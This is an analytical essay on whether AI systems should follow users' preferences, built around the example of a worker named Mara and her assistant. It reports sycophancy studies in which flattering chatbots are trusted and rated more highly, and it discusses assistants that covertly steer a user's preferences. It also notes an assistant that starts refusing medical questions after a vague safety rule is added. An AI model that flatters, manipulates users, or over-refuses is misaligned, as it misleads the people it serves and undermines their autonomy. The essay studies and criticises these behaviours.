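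The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

| Effect of flattering replies compared with the others | Real conflict, live chat | Imagined conflict, two experiments |
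|---|---|---|
| How far people felt they were in the right | 25% higher | 62% and 43% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair things | 10% lower | 28% and 21% lower |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. Whether people believed a reply came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to their judgements, so simply labelling AI advice is unlikely to solve the problem.

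Part of each gap may come from the other chatbot making people more self-critical, and the study measured people's intentions, not their actions. Still, the pattern is worrying in Mara's case. If her assistant told her that her father was unfair to complain about missed visits, she might rate the reply highly and feel less need to apologise. A system that learned from that rating would then give her more replies like it.

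In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar tension in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

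In separate data from users who had submitted feedback, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though different people may have been giving feedback. They also mention that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to hand decisions over, which would make the ratings harder to dismiss as a lapse. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because researchers can seldom tell from a single conversation what a user values or does next.

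### Choosing to become someone else

People also face this problem without an AI system, when they make choices that will change them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as having a first child or, in a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. A person can't know what these are like until she has done them, and doing them may change what she cares about most. So she can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much she would value it. Paul suggests she can instead ask whether she wants to discover the new life and the new preferences that come with it.

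Mara would face such a choice if she considered leaving her job to care for her father full-time. Her assistant might tell her that most people who did this were glad they had. That is useful to know, but it has the same weakness as the final rule, because caring for a parent may have changed what those people count as a good life.

Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic about calculation. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person should take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value, and he allows her some freedom in setting the weights. We can apply this to the three weeks of messages by giving the original Mara's scores a weight of w and the changed Mara's a weight of 1 − w. Sending messages then scores −300w + 300(1 − w), and leaving Mara alone scores 30w − 300(1 − w). Sending messages scores higher whenever w is below about 0.65, so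 it does so even if the original Mara has 60% of the weight. If the changed Mara counts only when she comes to exist, leaving Mara alone scores 30, and sending messages scores higher only when w is below 0.45.

The weights therefore matter a great deal, as does whether merely possible selves count. An assistant could also shift the average by making the changed Mara's preferences more intense. But Pettigrew is writing about a person choosing for herself, and Mara has a standing to make this choice that her assistant lacks. She can decide to risk becoming someone with different priorities, much as she can consent to an operation. An assistant that makes the same change without asking takes that decision from her, even if it uses the weights she would have chosen.

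### Tests for a legitimate change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that alignment should govern how AI systems change people's preferences, since some influence is unavoidable. They want these changes to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good information, protected against manipulation, and empowering.

A later version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for limiting influence. At each point in time, it measures the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those she would have under some baseline, and it caps the total. Suppose Mara would pick the shift 80% of the time without her assistant, but picks it 82%, 85% and 90% of the time over three weeks of using it. The distances are 2, 5 and 10 percentage points, and their total of 17 would exceed a cap of 15.

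But if the assistant told Mara about paid family leave, she might go from 80% to 30% in a single week, and that much bigger change would have a much better explanation. The paper mainly addresses large or rapid changes that leave the person worse off, so its defenders could make an exception here. They would then need to say by whose standards she is worse off, which is where the four rules differed. They would also need to defend the baseline, because if Mara's manager punishes refusals, the 80% already reflects the effect of his threats.

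Reflective endorsement is a weak test if it comes only afterwards, since influence that changes Mara's preference may also change what she endorses. People who have adapted to unjust limits often approve of their lives. It is more informative to ask how the change came about:

| How Mara came to prefer the shift | Would she approve afterwards? | What counts for or against the change |
|---|---|---|
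| She learned that her father now has company every Sunday | Probably | She has a true and relevant reason, and can check it |
| The assistant kept telling her that she owed him nothing | Probably | It worked by flattering her, and left out his side |
| The assistant stopped mentioning visits, and she stopped thinking of them | Probably | She never considered the question |

A developer could also ask whether users would still accept the influence if they knew the reason for it. Mara would lose nothing by knowing why the assistant told her about her father's company. If she learned that it had dropped visits from her list because she was easier to please without them, she would probably want them back. This test isn't perfect, because some people will accept almost anything, but it is hard to pass by manipulation alone.

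### Lang's Anchoring Problem

These tests are for influence that comes from the system. An assistant also has to respond when a user says she has changed. As Keswani and colleagues argue, which preference it should then follow depends on whether her values have really changed. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, looks for a way to tell whether they have.

Lang discusses AI advisers that help people live by their own values. He prefers them to generic advisers with a fixed creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, for three reasons. A person has little reason to choose a Calvinist adviser unless she already leans towards Calvinism, whereas a personalised adviser can start from whatever she believes. General principles also give too little guidance to someone who must arrange care for a dying parent or choose between two good careers. And when a user's views are developing,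 a generic adviser can only defend its creed, while a personalised one can develop with her.

His adviser would build two models from what the user says and perhaps from records of her behaviour. One describes her as she is, and the other describes her "aspirational self", the person she wants to be. The adviser then gives the advice that it predicts will bring the first closer to the second. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian wants to return to her diet, and asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has cooked. The adviser reminds her of her aim, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Lang sees three possible explanations:

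- The adviser's models were wrong about her.
- They were right, but her values have since changed.
- They are still right, but she is making excuses or doesn't know herself.

An AI adviser faces the Anchoring Problem when a user's stated values change. If it sticks to her original values, which Lang calls "dropping anchor", it may hold her to values she no longer has. If it adopts whatever she says now, "chasing the horizon", it may help her excuse every lapse. An honest user can often resolve this by saying she "never" held the value or "no longer" holds it, but someone making excuses can say the same.

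To separate a change of mind from an excuse, Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard. In some conflicts, a person values two compatible things, such as a mountain hike and a concert, but can't have both today. In others, the person sees the same choice in two opposed ways. A committed vegetarian, for example, may think the taste of meat shouldn't count at all but still be tempted by it. Callard calls the outlook a person endorses when deliberating "dominant" and the other "subordinate". Lang would have the adviser support the dominant outlook by default but keep it open to challenge, because a subordinate outlook can be the start of a better one, as Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim was.

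Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user work out together what has happened. The adviser can compare the user's statements and behaviour over long periods, and the user knows what her life is like. Each can ask the other for reasons. She has to prove only that her new values are now hers, not that they are good. A sudden, major change with little explanation calls for more evidence than a small one with an obvious cause. Guilt or a sense of self-betrayal suggests an excuse, while feeling estranged from the old value suggests a real change. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits.

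This is a better answer than any fixed rule about early or late preferences, because it depends on why the preference changed. But the signs are unreliable. People who leave a strict religion may feel guilty for years even though they have changed their minds, and people can fluently explain choices they never made. The method also favours users who are good at explaining themselves, and Lang leaves open how to adapt it for those with little self-insight.

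A more serious difficulty is that the adviser may have caused the change it is judging. Lang calls this the "interference problem". A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description of herself and then grow into it. Lang replies that advertisers, friends and family already influence us, and that an adviser could by default stick to plain facts and neutral wording. But an AI adviser may learn how to talk to us from millions of ratings, which a friend doesn't usually do. Cheng and colleagues found effects after a single conversation, so co-reasoning can itself influence the user, especially if developers train the adviser on her approval.

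Lang's adviser would tell a user only what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to be, never what she ought to do without qualification. Its advice is a descriptive claim about her aspirations, so it supports a norm only if there are independent reasons to trust those aspirations.

### Mara after six months

In January, Mara told her assistant that she wanted to be someone who saw her father every Sunday. By July, she works most Sundays. When the assistant mentions her aim, she says, "That isn't me any more." An assistant that drops anchor would urge her to visit every week, one that chases the horizon would delete the aim and suggest more shifts, and one that co-reasons would ask her what changed. Lang gives three explanations for such a change, but the list should include a fourth, that the assistant caused it.

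| Explanation | What would support it | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| It misunderstood her | She only ever meant the weeks when he was very ill | Correct the record |
| Her values changed | She and her father have talked, and both prefer a long visit once a month | Update the aim |
| She is making excuses | Her reason changes each time, and she avoids his calls | Keep the aim on record, and suggest something easier, such as a short visit |
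| It changed her | It listed shifts first for months, and her view moved afterwards | Tell her, and present both options evenly |

The assistant is badly placed to judge the last row from a conversation, particularly if its training rewards it for pleasing Mara. A log of what it showed her and when would help, if she or an outside auditor could read it. The developer could also have the assistant list the shift and the visit in random order for two months. If Mara went back to choosing visits, the old order was probably affecting her picks. If she didn't, the old order might still have influenced her, because its effect could last after the order changed. In the meantime, the developer shouldn't treat picks made under the old order as independent evidence of what she wants.

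Lang's adviser may refuse to revise its picture of Mara until she gives a convincing explanation, but this doesn't entitle it to refuse her instructions. If she asks for a shift this Sunday, the assistant can book it and record that her longer-term aim is uncertain. If she hears about the months of one-sided suggestions, thinks it over and decides that she likes her new life, the assistant should follow that decision about her Sundays from then on. But her decision wouldn't justify the assistant's having steered her toward that life without telling her.

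## When should an assistant not follow a user's preference, and who decides?

Mara's brother has begun to help with their father's care, and the two of them share an assistant that answers their father's questions about appointments and tests. His latest scan is bad. Mara wants the assistant to tell him. Her brother wants it to keep the result from him, because he thinks the news would crush him. If every user's preference became a norm, we would get this argument:

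1. An assistant ought to do what each of its users prefers.
2. Mara prefers that it tell her father about the scan.
3. Her brother prefers that it not tell him.
4. Therefore, the assistant ought to tell him and ought not to tell him.

No assistant can follow both Mara's preference and her brother's, just as none could get the same Sunday shift for both Mara and her colleague Tom. But Mara and Tom each wanted something for themselves, while Mara and her brother disagree about how to treat someone else.

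We could say instead that the assistant owes Mara disclosure and her brother silence. That would explain what each of them could complain about, but not what the assistant owes their father, who is ill. If we weighed the two preferences by strength, what he learns about his own body would depend on which of his children felt more strongly.

Suppose the father later asks why the assistant hid the scan. "Your son preferred it" gives him no reason to accept what happened. T. M. Scanlon bases his theory of right and wrong on this demand for justification. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a general basis for living together. "Tell patients what they want to know about their own illness" might pass that test, since Mara, her brother and their father could each want its protection when ill. "Do what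 the patient's more insistent child prefers" almost certainly fails. The father's own wishes still matter because the first principle lets him decide what he is told, just as Mara gets to decide about her own Sundays. If he would rather not know, the assistant should stay silent.

### Leaving some preferences out

A developer might try to keep preferences as the basis for norms but filter out objectionable preferences. The economist John Harsanyi and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin each proposed a well-known filter.

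Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought morality should promote the satisfaction of people's preferences, but in a 1977 paper he excluded antisocial ones, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our duties to others rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. On this view, no one has a duty to help Caligula satisfy his wish to torment his prisoners, however well it fits with his other wishes.

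Dworkin excluded a broader set of preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what the person holding them has or does, from external preferences, which are about what other people have or do. He argued that when a government justifies a policy by adding up what people want, it should leave out all external preferences, including benevolent ones.

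Suppose a rehabilitation clinic has one free place. Mara's father wants it with a strength of 6, and a stranger in greater need wants it with a strength of 8. Ten neighbours who don't need the clinic each prefer, with a strength of 0.5, that Mara's father get it.

| Which preferences count | Mara's father | The stranger |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6 + (10 × 0.5) = 11 | 8 |
| All but antisocial ones, if the neighbours are fond of her father | 11 | 8 |
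| All but antisocial ones, if the neighbours despise the stranger's religion | 6 | 8 |
| Personal ones only, whatever the neighbours' motive | 6 | 8 |

Dworkin defends his rule by arguing that adding up preferences appeals to us because it seems to treat everyone as an equal. Once the neighbours' views count, the stranger loses because fewer people care about him, which Dworkin described as a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected in 1979 that her father's preference and each neighbour's count only once, and that Dworkin's rule doesn't count the neighbours' at all. Hart is right that no preference is counted twice. Dworkin's argument is stronger if it rests directly on equality, since a method that is supposed to give everyone's interests equal weight can't also give weight to the view that some people's interests matter more.

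Harsanyi's filter therefore relies on a norm of goodwill, and Dworkin's on a norm of equal concern. Neither norm comes from the preferences it filters, because a town of bigots might vote against both. This is a particular difficulty for Harsanyi. If satisfying preferences is what makes an outcome good, satisfying a sadist's preferences should make the outcome better, and Harsanyi needs some other value to explain why it doesn't.

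The filters also fail in different ways. Harsanyi's depends on motives, so it would allow the brother's wish about the scan, which is kind but would keep a man ignorant of his own illness. It would also allow harm that people do for convenience. Dworkin's would exclude both siblings' wishes and leave only their father's. But if an assistant applied it to everything, it couldn't help Mara send her father flowers, because her wish that he have them is external. Dworkin was writing about how governments distribute benefits and burdens, whereas Mara takes nothing from anyone else when she spends her own money on flowers. A sensible version for assistants would exclude external preferences when the system is deciding what someone else is entitled to, and allow them when a user is giving away something of her own.

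Applying Harsanyi's filter would also require knowing people's motives, which ratings don't usually show. The neighbours would click the same button whether they felt affection for one man or contempt for the other.

### Why counting more people does not solve the problem

Developers often respond to disagreement by asking more people. Suppose 100 raters read a text message from a man to his girlfriend: "Send me a photo so I know you're really at work." He sends one like it every day. Forty raters recognise a pattern of control, and 60 see an ordinary message from a worried boyfriend. The majority label is "not abusive", and a system trained on that label may help him write more of these messages.

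The label accurately describes what most of the raters thought, but even a unanimous label would only describe their opinion. If the messages are abusive, that is because of what they do to the woman who receives them, and the 60 raters have missed the abuse.

More raters would help only if each of them were likely to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785, for voters who judge independently and are equally likely to be correct:

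| Chance that one rater recognises the abuse | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 75% | About 98% |
| 40% | About 25% | About 2% |

With raters like those in the example, a bigger panel makes the wrong label almost certain. To find out which row applies, a developer needs some other way of recognising abuse, such as the testimony of people who have lived with it. The developer might then give more weight to those people's labels. That could well be right, but the developer can't use the same vote to decide whom to trust.

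Combining preferences has a further problem when there are more than two options. Imagine that Mara, her brother and their aunt rank three plans for the scan:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Tell him now | Tell him after his treatment | Never tell him |
| Her brother | Tell him after his treatment | Never tell him | Tell him now |
| Their aunt | Never tell him | Tell him now | Tell him after his treatment |

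Two of the three prefer telling him now to waiting, two prefer waiting to never telling him, and two prefer never telling him to telling him now. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the result depends on which pair they vote on first. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of modest-looking conditions. Rules that also use the strength of preferences can avoid his result, but they give people a reason to exaggerate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this among their objections to aggregation, along with the concern that combined preferences may not reflect welfare or what is morally acceptable.

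They also point out that developers often confuse a rater's overall preference between replies with the rater's judgement on one particular norm, such as whether a message is threatening. A rater might prefer a witty reply overall and still see that it humiliates somebody. If the developer records only the overall choice, the data won't show that the rater found the reply humiliating.

The people who give the feedback used to train an AI system are rarely the people it affects. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which usually fewer than 100 people give feedback, following guidelines written by a few developers and researchers. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) similarly argues that current methods impose a narrow group's normative preferences on a very broad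 one. It calls for more participation, more room for differing values, and standards that depend on where people use a system.

### What a fair procedure adds

Yet we let majorities settle some things, and we think the losing side should usually accept the result. The political philosopher John Rawls explained part of the reason in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by comparing procedures. Whether a defendant is guilty doesn't depend on the trial, so even a fair trial can convict an innocent person. With fair bets, there is no separate standard for who should end up with the money, so any distribution that results is fair because the betting was fair.

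A fair procedure can reach the wrong answer about whether the boyfriend's messages are abusive, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person. A vote could fully settle whether a shared assistant should greet a family formally or casually, because the right greeting is whichever one they choose. For questions like the one about abuse, a fair procedure still makes mistakes less likely by including people who know what others overlook. It also gives those who disagree a reason to accept the decision for now, because they had a say and can challenge it later.

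Ordinary rating has few of these features. The 100 raters didn't know they were making a rule for strangers, they never heard from anyone who had received such messages, and the girlfriend has no way to appeal. A developer could convene a panel that includes people with experience of controlling relationships, let them exchange reasons before they vote, publish the decision, and reconsider it when people complain. A 60–40 vote would then have some authority over what the developer does next, though it wouldn't make the messages harmless.

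### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align an AI system with the normative standards appropriate to its social role, rather than with anybody's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. A narrow system would be aligned with the standards for its task, and a general-purpose system with the ideal of a good assistant. These standards apply to whatever fills the role, much as a pharmacist shouldn't hand out certain drugs without a prescription, however much the customer wants them.

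Preferences then become information the system needs to do its job. A good assistant has to know what Mara wants, just as a good tailor has to know what the customer likes, but the standard of good work doesn't come from the customer alone. The same wish can also call for different responses in different roles. Here is how the approach might handle the brother's wish to keep the scan from his father:

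| System | Plausible role norm | What it does about the brother's wish |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's results service | Give patients their own results if they want them | Doesn't follow it, but could pass his worry on to the doctor |
| The brother's writing assistant | Help him write his own letters, without lying for him | Helps him write a warm letter that leaves out the scan |
| The family's shared assistant | Be honest with everyone it serves | Asks the father how much he wants to know |

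Unlike preference matching, this approach can explain why the brother isn't wrong to leave the scan out of his letter but the hospital may be wrong to leave it out of its records. It also removes the need to find one set of values for every AI system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect many systems, each with its own norms, to serve people with different values.

A serious worry is that some people negotiate from a weak position and others can't negotiate at all. Suppose Mara's employer buys an assistant that fills the rota and invites staff to help write its norms. The manager wants the assistant to keep messaging people until they accept a shift. Mara can't afford to lose her job, so she agrees. Her agreement reflects her weak position, much as an adaptive preference would, and a norm that rests on it has the same problem. Her father may be too ill to take part, and nobody will think to invite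 the patients who wait longer when an exhausted nurse makes mistakes.

Defenders can reply that the agreement must be one that people would make as equals, with somebody speaking for those who are absent. That is a better standard, but under it the norm is justified largely by the fairness of the imagined conditions, and actual signatures are evidence that people would accept the norm under those conditions. Mara's signature, for example, counts for little if she would have refused to sign when she had another job to go to.

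Another worry is that role norms may only record existing customs. In a 1961 survey by the psychiatrist Donald Oken, about 90% of the doctors who replied preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. When Dennis Novack and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to doctors in 1979, 97% of those who replied preferred to tell them. An assistant that learned the role of a good doctor from practice in 1961 would have sided with Mara's brother. Doctors' expectations of each other are norms only in the social-science sense, so someone still has to show that they are good.

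People can partly answer this worry by using a role's own purpose to criticise how it is performed. Doctors are supposed to serve their patients, and patients who don't know what is wrong with them can't plan their last months or give informed consent to treatment. That was a reason to tell them in 1961, whatever most doctors preferred. But a role's purpose doesn't always help. A butler's job may once have included lying to his employer's wife about where her husband had been, and doing that job better would have made things worse for her. To criticise the job itself, we have to ask whether everyone it affects, including her, has reason to accept it.

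### Principles that people with different values could accept

In his 2020 paper, Gabriel starts from that larger question and considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for values, such as human rights, that different traditions already support for their own reasons. Another is to use Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. The last is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method, which brings back the problems with majorities.

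In 2023, Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance in a game where participants harvested trees in either dense or sparse fields. Participants also chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, either to raise the group's total harvest or to help the worst-off players. Those who chose without knowing which field they would get were more likely to choose helping the worst-off.

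This result supports a norm only if choices made without knowledge of one's own position deserve authority. That premise is easier to defend than "an assistant ought to do what its users prefer", because nobody could rig the principle in their own favour, which explains why the person who does badly should accept the outcome. The premise is still open to dispute, since a cautious person behind the veil might protect the worst-off mainly out of fear of being one of them.

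In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) focus on the need for justification. They criticise two popular targets for AI systems, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", for giving too little guidance when several parties are involved. "Be helpful", for example, doesn't tell the family's assistant whether to help Mara or her brother. They also think the usual defences of these targets are the wrong kind, because they don't justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They propose that AI systems should follow principles that result from fair processes.

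This has a lot in common with the role-norm proposal, and a fair process could well produce different principles for hospitals and writing assistants. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from what a system is for, so their approach gives more guidance in familiar roles. Gabriel and Keeling start from what people in a society with many moralities can justify to each other, which is more useful when a role is new or is itself the problem. Both approaches have to deal with disagreement about fairness. Mara's brother may think a fair process gives a family one joint voice, while Mara thinks each person should have their own. To settle this by a fair process, they would first have to agree on which process is fair, so in practice they would have to start from an imperfect one and defend it partly by what it does for people with little power.

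### How far personalisation should go

Each of these approaches leaves many choices to users. No fair process would need to settle whether Mara gets her answers in long or short paragraphs. Kirk and colleagues ask how much should be left to users. They describe personalised alignment as conditioning a language model on the user. An ordinary model predicts each word from the words before it, p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁). A personalised model also uses information about the user, U, and predicts p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, U). This information can come from the user's explicit requests or from what the system infers about her.

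One argument for adapting a model to each user is that a single default serves some users poorly. When researchers asked the language model WebGPT what a wedding looks like, its answer favoured Western and American customs. A model that has information about its user could do better, and could also adapt to people who speak a minority dialect or have a disability. Kirk and colleagues think personalisation might also give users a sense of ownership, instead of the powerlessness that many feel towards social media algorithms.

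Kirk and colleagues pair these benefits with risks, and often the same feature produces both. The more useful an assistant is, the more a person may come to depend on it. A warmer assistant may lead her to reveal more than she should. One that reflects her values may also confirm her prejudices, and if millions of people use such assistants, society could become more divided. Communities that the defaults serve badly might have to do the most unpaid work to correct them. Some users will also personalise for bad ends, such as adapting a model to write misogynistic comments and post them at scale.

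The risks also depend on how the system learns about its users. Inferring traits from people's behaviour is more likely to invade their privacy and stereotype them, while asking for ratings tends to reinforce what they already like. Kirk and colleagues don't claim, for either method, that users would endorse the result on reflection.

They propose three tiers of limits, in which nothing at a lower tier may break the rules of a higher one:

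| Tier | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | Governments and international bodies | No model may produce child abuse material or incite genocide |
| Organisational limits | The company or community behind the model | One developer allows "anti-woke" jokes, and another doesn't |
| Free personalisation | The user | Reading level, style, what the assistant remembers |

This scheme is practical and partly answers who decides, but it doesn't tell us which limits are right. A law can be unjust, and Kirk and colleagues accept that companies may set their limits for profit as well as for ethical reasons. They call setting the bounds "inherently a normative decision" and mention several philosophers who might help, but those philosophers would draw the line in different places. For example, a user who generates racist jokes and never shows them to anyone might be within his rights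 under Mill's principle, since he harms nobody else. A Kantian could object that the jokes deny other people's dignity even if nobody else hears them.

The bottom tier also needs care, because a choice about style can affect somebody else. Suppose Mara's brother asks the shared assistant to keep everything cheerful. He has only asked for a tone, but if the assistant then describes the scan cheerfully, his request also changes what his father believes.

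### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

In practice, the organisational tier consists largely of documents that developers write for their own models. OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, while the new one describes what Claude is and how it should behave.

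OpenAI uses a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries in its Model Spec, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Users can switch off some defaults but not the top-level rules. Anthropic also distinguishes between itself, businesses that build on its models, and end users, and it gives Claude rules of thumb for weighing helpfulness against other values. Anthropic's more specific guidelines take priority over general helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

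**Inferred wishes.** OpenAI's revised rules address Mara's ten picks almost directly. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, explains that a preference the model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The model should also keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. If it pays bills automatically and a supplier's bank details change, it should ask before paying. Users can explicitly request a point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses they would like it. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement, asking it to look for the goals behind a request and interpret the request neither too literally nor too liberally.

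**Wellbeing.** OpenAI wants its models to consider how users might respond if they knew facts they had overlooked or had a chance to think. For example, a model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarizes this as warning people about a bad idea and then letting them go ahead. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and also to care about their long-term wellbeing. It wants Claude to lean towards respecting a user's choice when a legal activity endangers only that user.

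**Third parties.** OpenAI's models should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of the people affected, and follow relevant social norms. The red lines at the top of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, start from the statement that human safety and human rights are "paramount". Anthropic's constitution rules out harming or deceiving third parties on a user's behalf, and asks Claude to be considerate towards people it isn't working for. Under either document, an assistant should probably refuse if Mara's brother told it to assure his father that the scan was clear. It is harder to decide whether the assistant should stay silent at the brother's request, and the general principles in the two documents don't settle it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a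 model what to do in difficult cases.

The companies justify their approaches differently. Before the October revision, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue independently. It argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality for a huge number of people. It prefers a chain of command because it values autonomy and intellectual freedom. This is a good argument against a model that overrules Mara about her Sundays. It is weaker in the case of her father's scan, because a model that obeys one sibling is also taking a side, and the person with the most at stake hasn't given any instruction. OpenAI also can't avoid moral judgements altogether, since its red lines and the order of the chain of command are moral judgements.

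Anthropic relies more on character and judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. The constitution suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position, which is close to a role norm. It also encourages Claude to act in ways that people with many different values could accept, as Gabriel and Keeling would want. An assistant that uses judgement can handle cases that no rule-writer foresaw, but its behaviour is harder for Mara's brother to predict, or for anyone outside the company to check.

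Neither document was negotiated among everyone it affects. Anthropic tried something closer to that in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result. The organisers understandably left out statements that lacked broad agreement, but a minority may be complaining about something the majority has missed. Anthropic also still decided whom to invite and what to do with the answers.

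Mara's father has no place in a chain of command that runs from the developer to the user, although the decision about his scan affects him more than anyone else. A developer could give him a place without waiting for a perfect procedure. It could have the shared assistant ask him early on, before there is any bad news, how much he wants to know and whom else it may tell. It could also prevent either of his children from changing his answer, and give people without accounts a way to complain about how an assistant has treated them.

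## Can a system learn reasons and values instead of bare preferences?

Suppose a man tells his family's AI assistant that he doesn't want to hear bad news. A month later he has to choose between two treatments, and the right choice depends on a scan that shows bad news. If he only wanted to keep bad news out of his weekends, the assistant can tell him on Monday. If he wanted his son to handle medical decisions, it should tell his son. He stated the same preference in both cases, so the assistant needs to know his reason to decide what to do. Critics of preference-based alignment therefore want AI systems to learn thick representations, which include the reasons behind people's preferences.

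### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a human decision in three stages. A person first evaluates her options by each value she brings to the choice, such as honesty or comfort. She then combines, or commensurates, these evaluations if she can, producing a ranking for the situation she is in. Finally, she chooses an action that more or less fits the ranking. In this model, people construct their preferences from their values.

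Suppose again that Mara rates the shift 7 for her career and 3 for her family, and an unpaid visit 4 and 8. Those numbers come from the evaluation stage, and reaching them may take a lot of thought. To judge what a visit would do for her family, she has to estimate what her father needs and whether her brother will be there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore doubt that a system can reduce values to a list of observable features. What Mara does next depends on how she commensurates:

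| How she combines the two ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| Career counts for 70% and family for 30% | The shift, by 5.8 to 5.2 |
| Family comes first, and career only breaks ties | The visit |
| The best option for her career that scores at least 5 for family | The visit |
| She can't find a way to compare them | No ranking |

The case in the last row is possible in this model. For example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy where she risks poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom might be unable to say that either is better.

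The three stages help separate the possible explanations of Mara's ten picks. If she is ambitious, she gives her career a large weight. If she is in debt, she also evaluates her options by how much they pay, and this will matter less once she has cleared the debt. If she picks shifts out of habit, she skips the first two stages and repeats an old decision.

To learn all this from her choices, a system would have to work backwards from the final stage, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may contain too little information. They suggest combining a more structured model of human decisions with language models, which have learned from text how people use words like "helpful". They say the three stages describe how people decide, not how an AI system should.

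### Why not just write the values down?

Zhi-Xuan is also a lead author of *Full-Stack Alignment*, which argues for aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them. Edelman and colleagues worry that users' values get lost as they pass through these systems and institutions. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily active users for the platform, and then quarterly revenue for the market.

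Edelman and colleagues also object that correcting people's preferences requires a standard from outside those preferences. They add that preference rankings miss what social practices mean. A ranking can record that a concertgoer would rather clap than sit still, but not that clapping is how an audience thanks the musicians. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings make the disagreement look like a difference in taste, even though each side has arguments that the other could answer.

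Developers can instead state values in ordinary language, as they do in prompts and constitutions, but Edelman and colleagues object that text alone doesn't settle how values relate to each other. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, and the assistant's instructions say "be helpful". Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the concepts would do some of both. The assistant has to rely on patterns from its training, and nobody can verify in advance which response it will choose. If the developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the assistant may start refusing every medical question. Free text also allows slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered position or just loyalty to a political side.

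This criticism is strongest against short lists of principles. A longer document can explain that learning matters more than passing, and why. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law, which is written in words but comes with precedents and procedures for interpretation. Anthropic's 2026 constitution is much thicker than the list it replaced.

### Four ways to limit what counts as a value

Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which put some structure on values without choosing them for people. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains how people build sentences but not what they say. They group existing ideas into four kinds of constraint. The last column of the table applies each kind to a statement Mara might make, "I never turn down a shift."

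| Constraint | What a value or norm has to do | Mara's statement |
|---|---|---|
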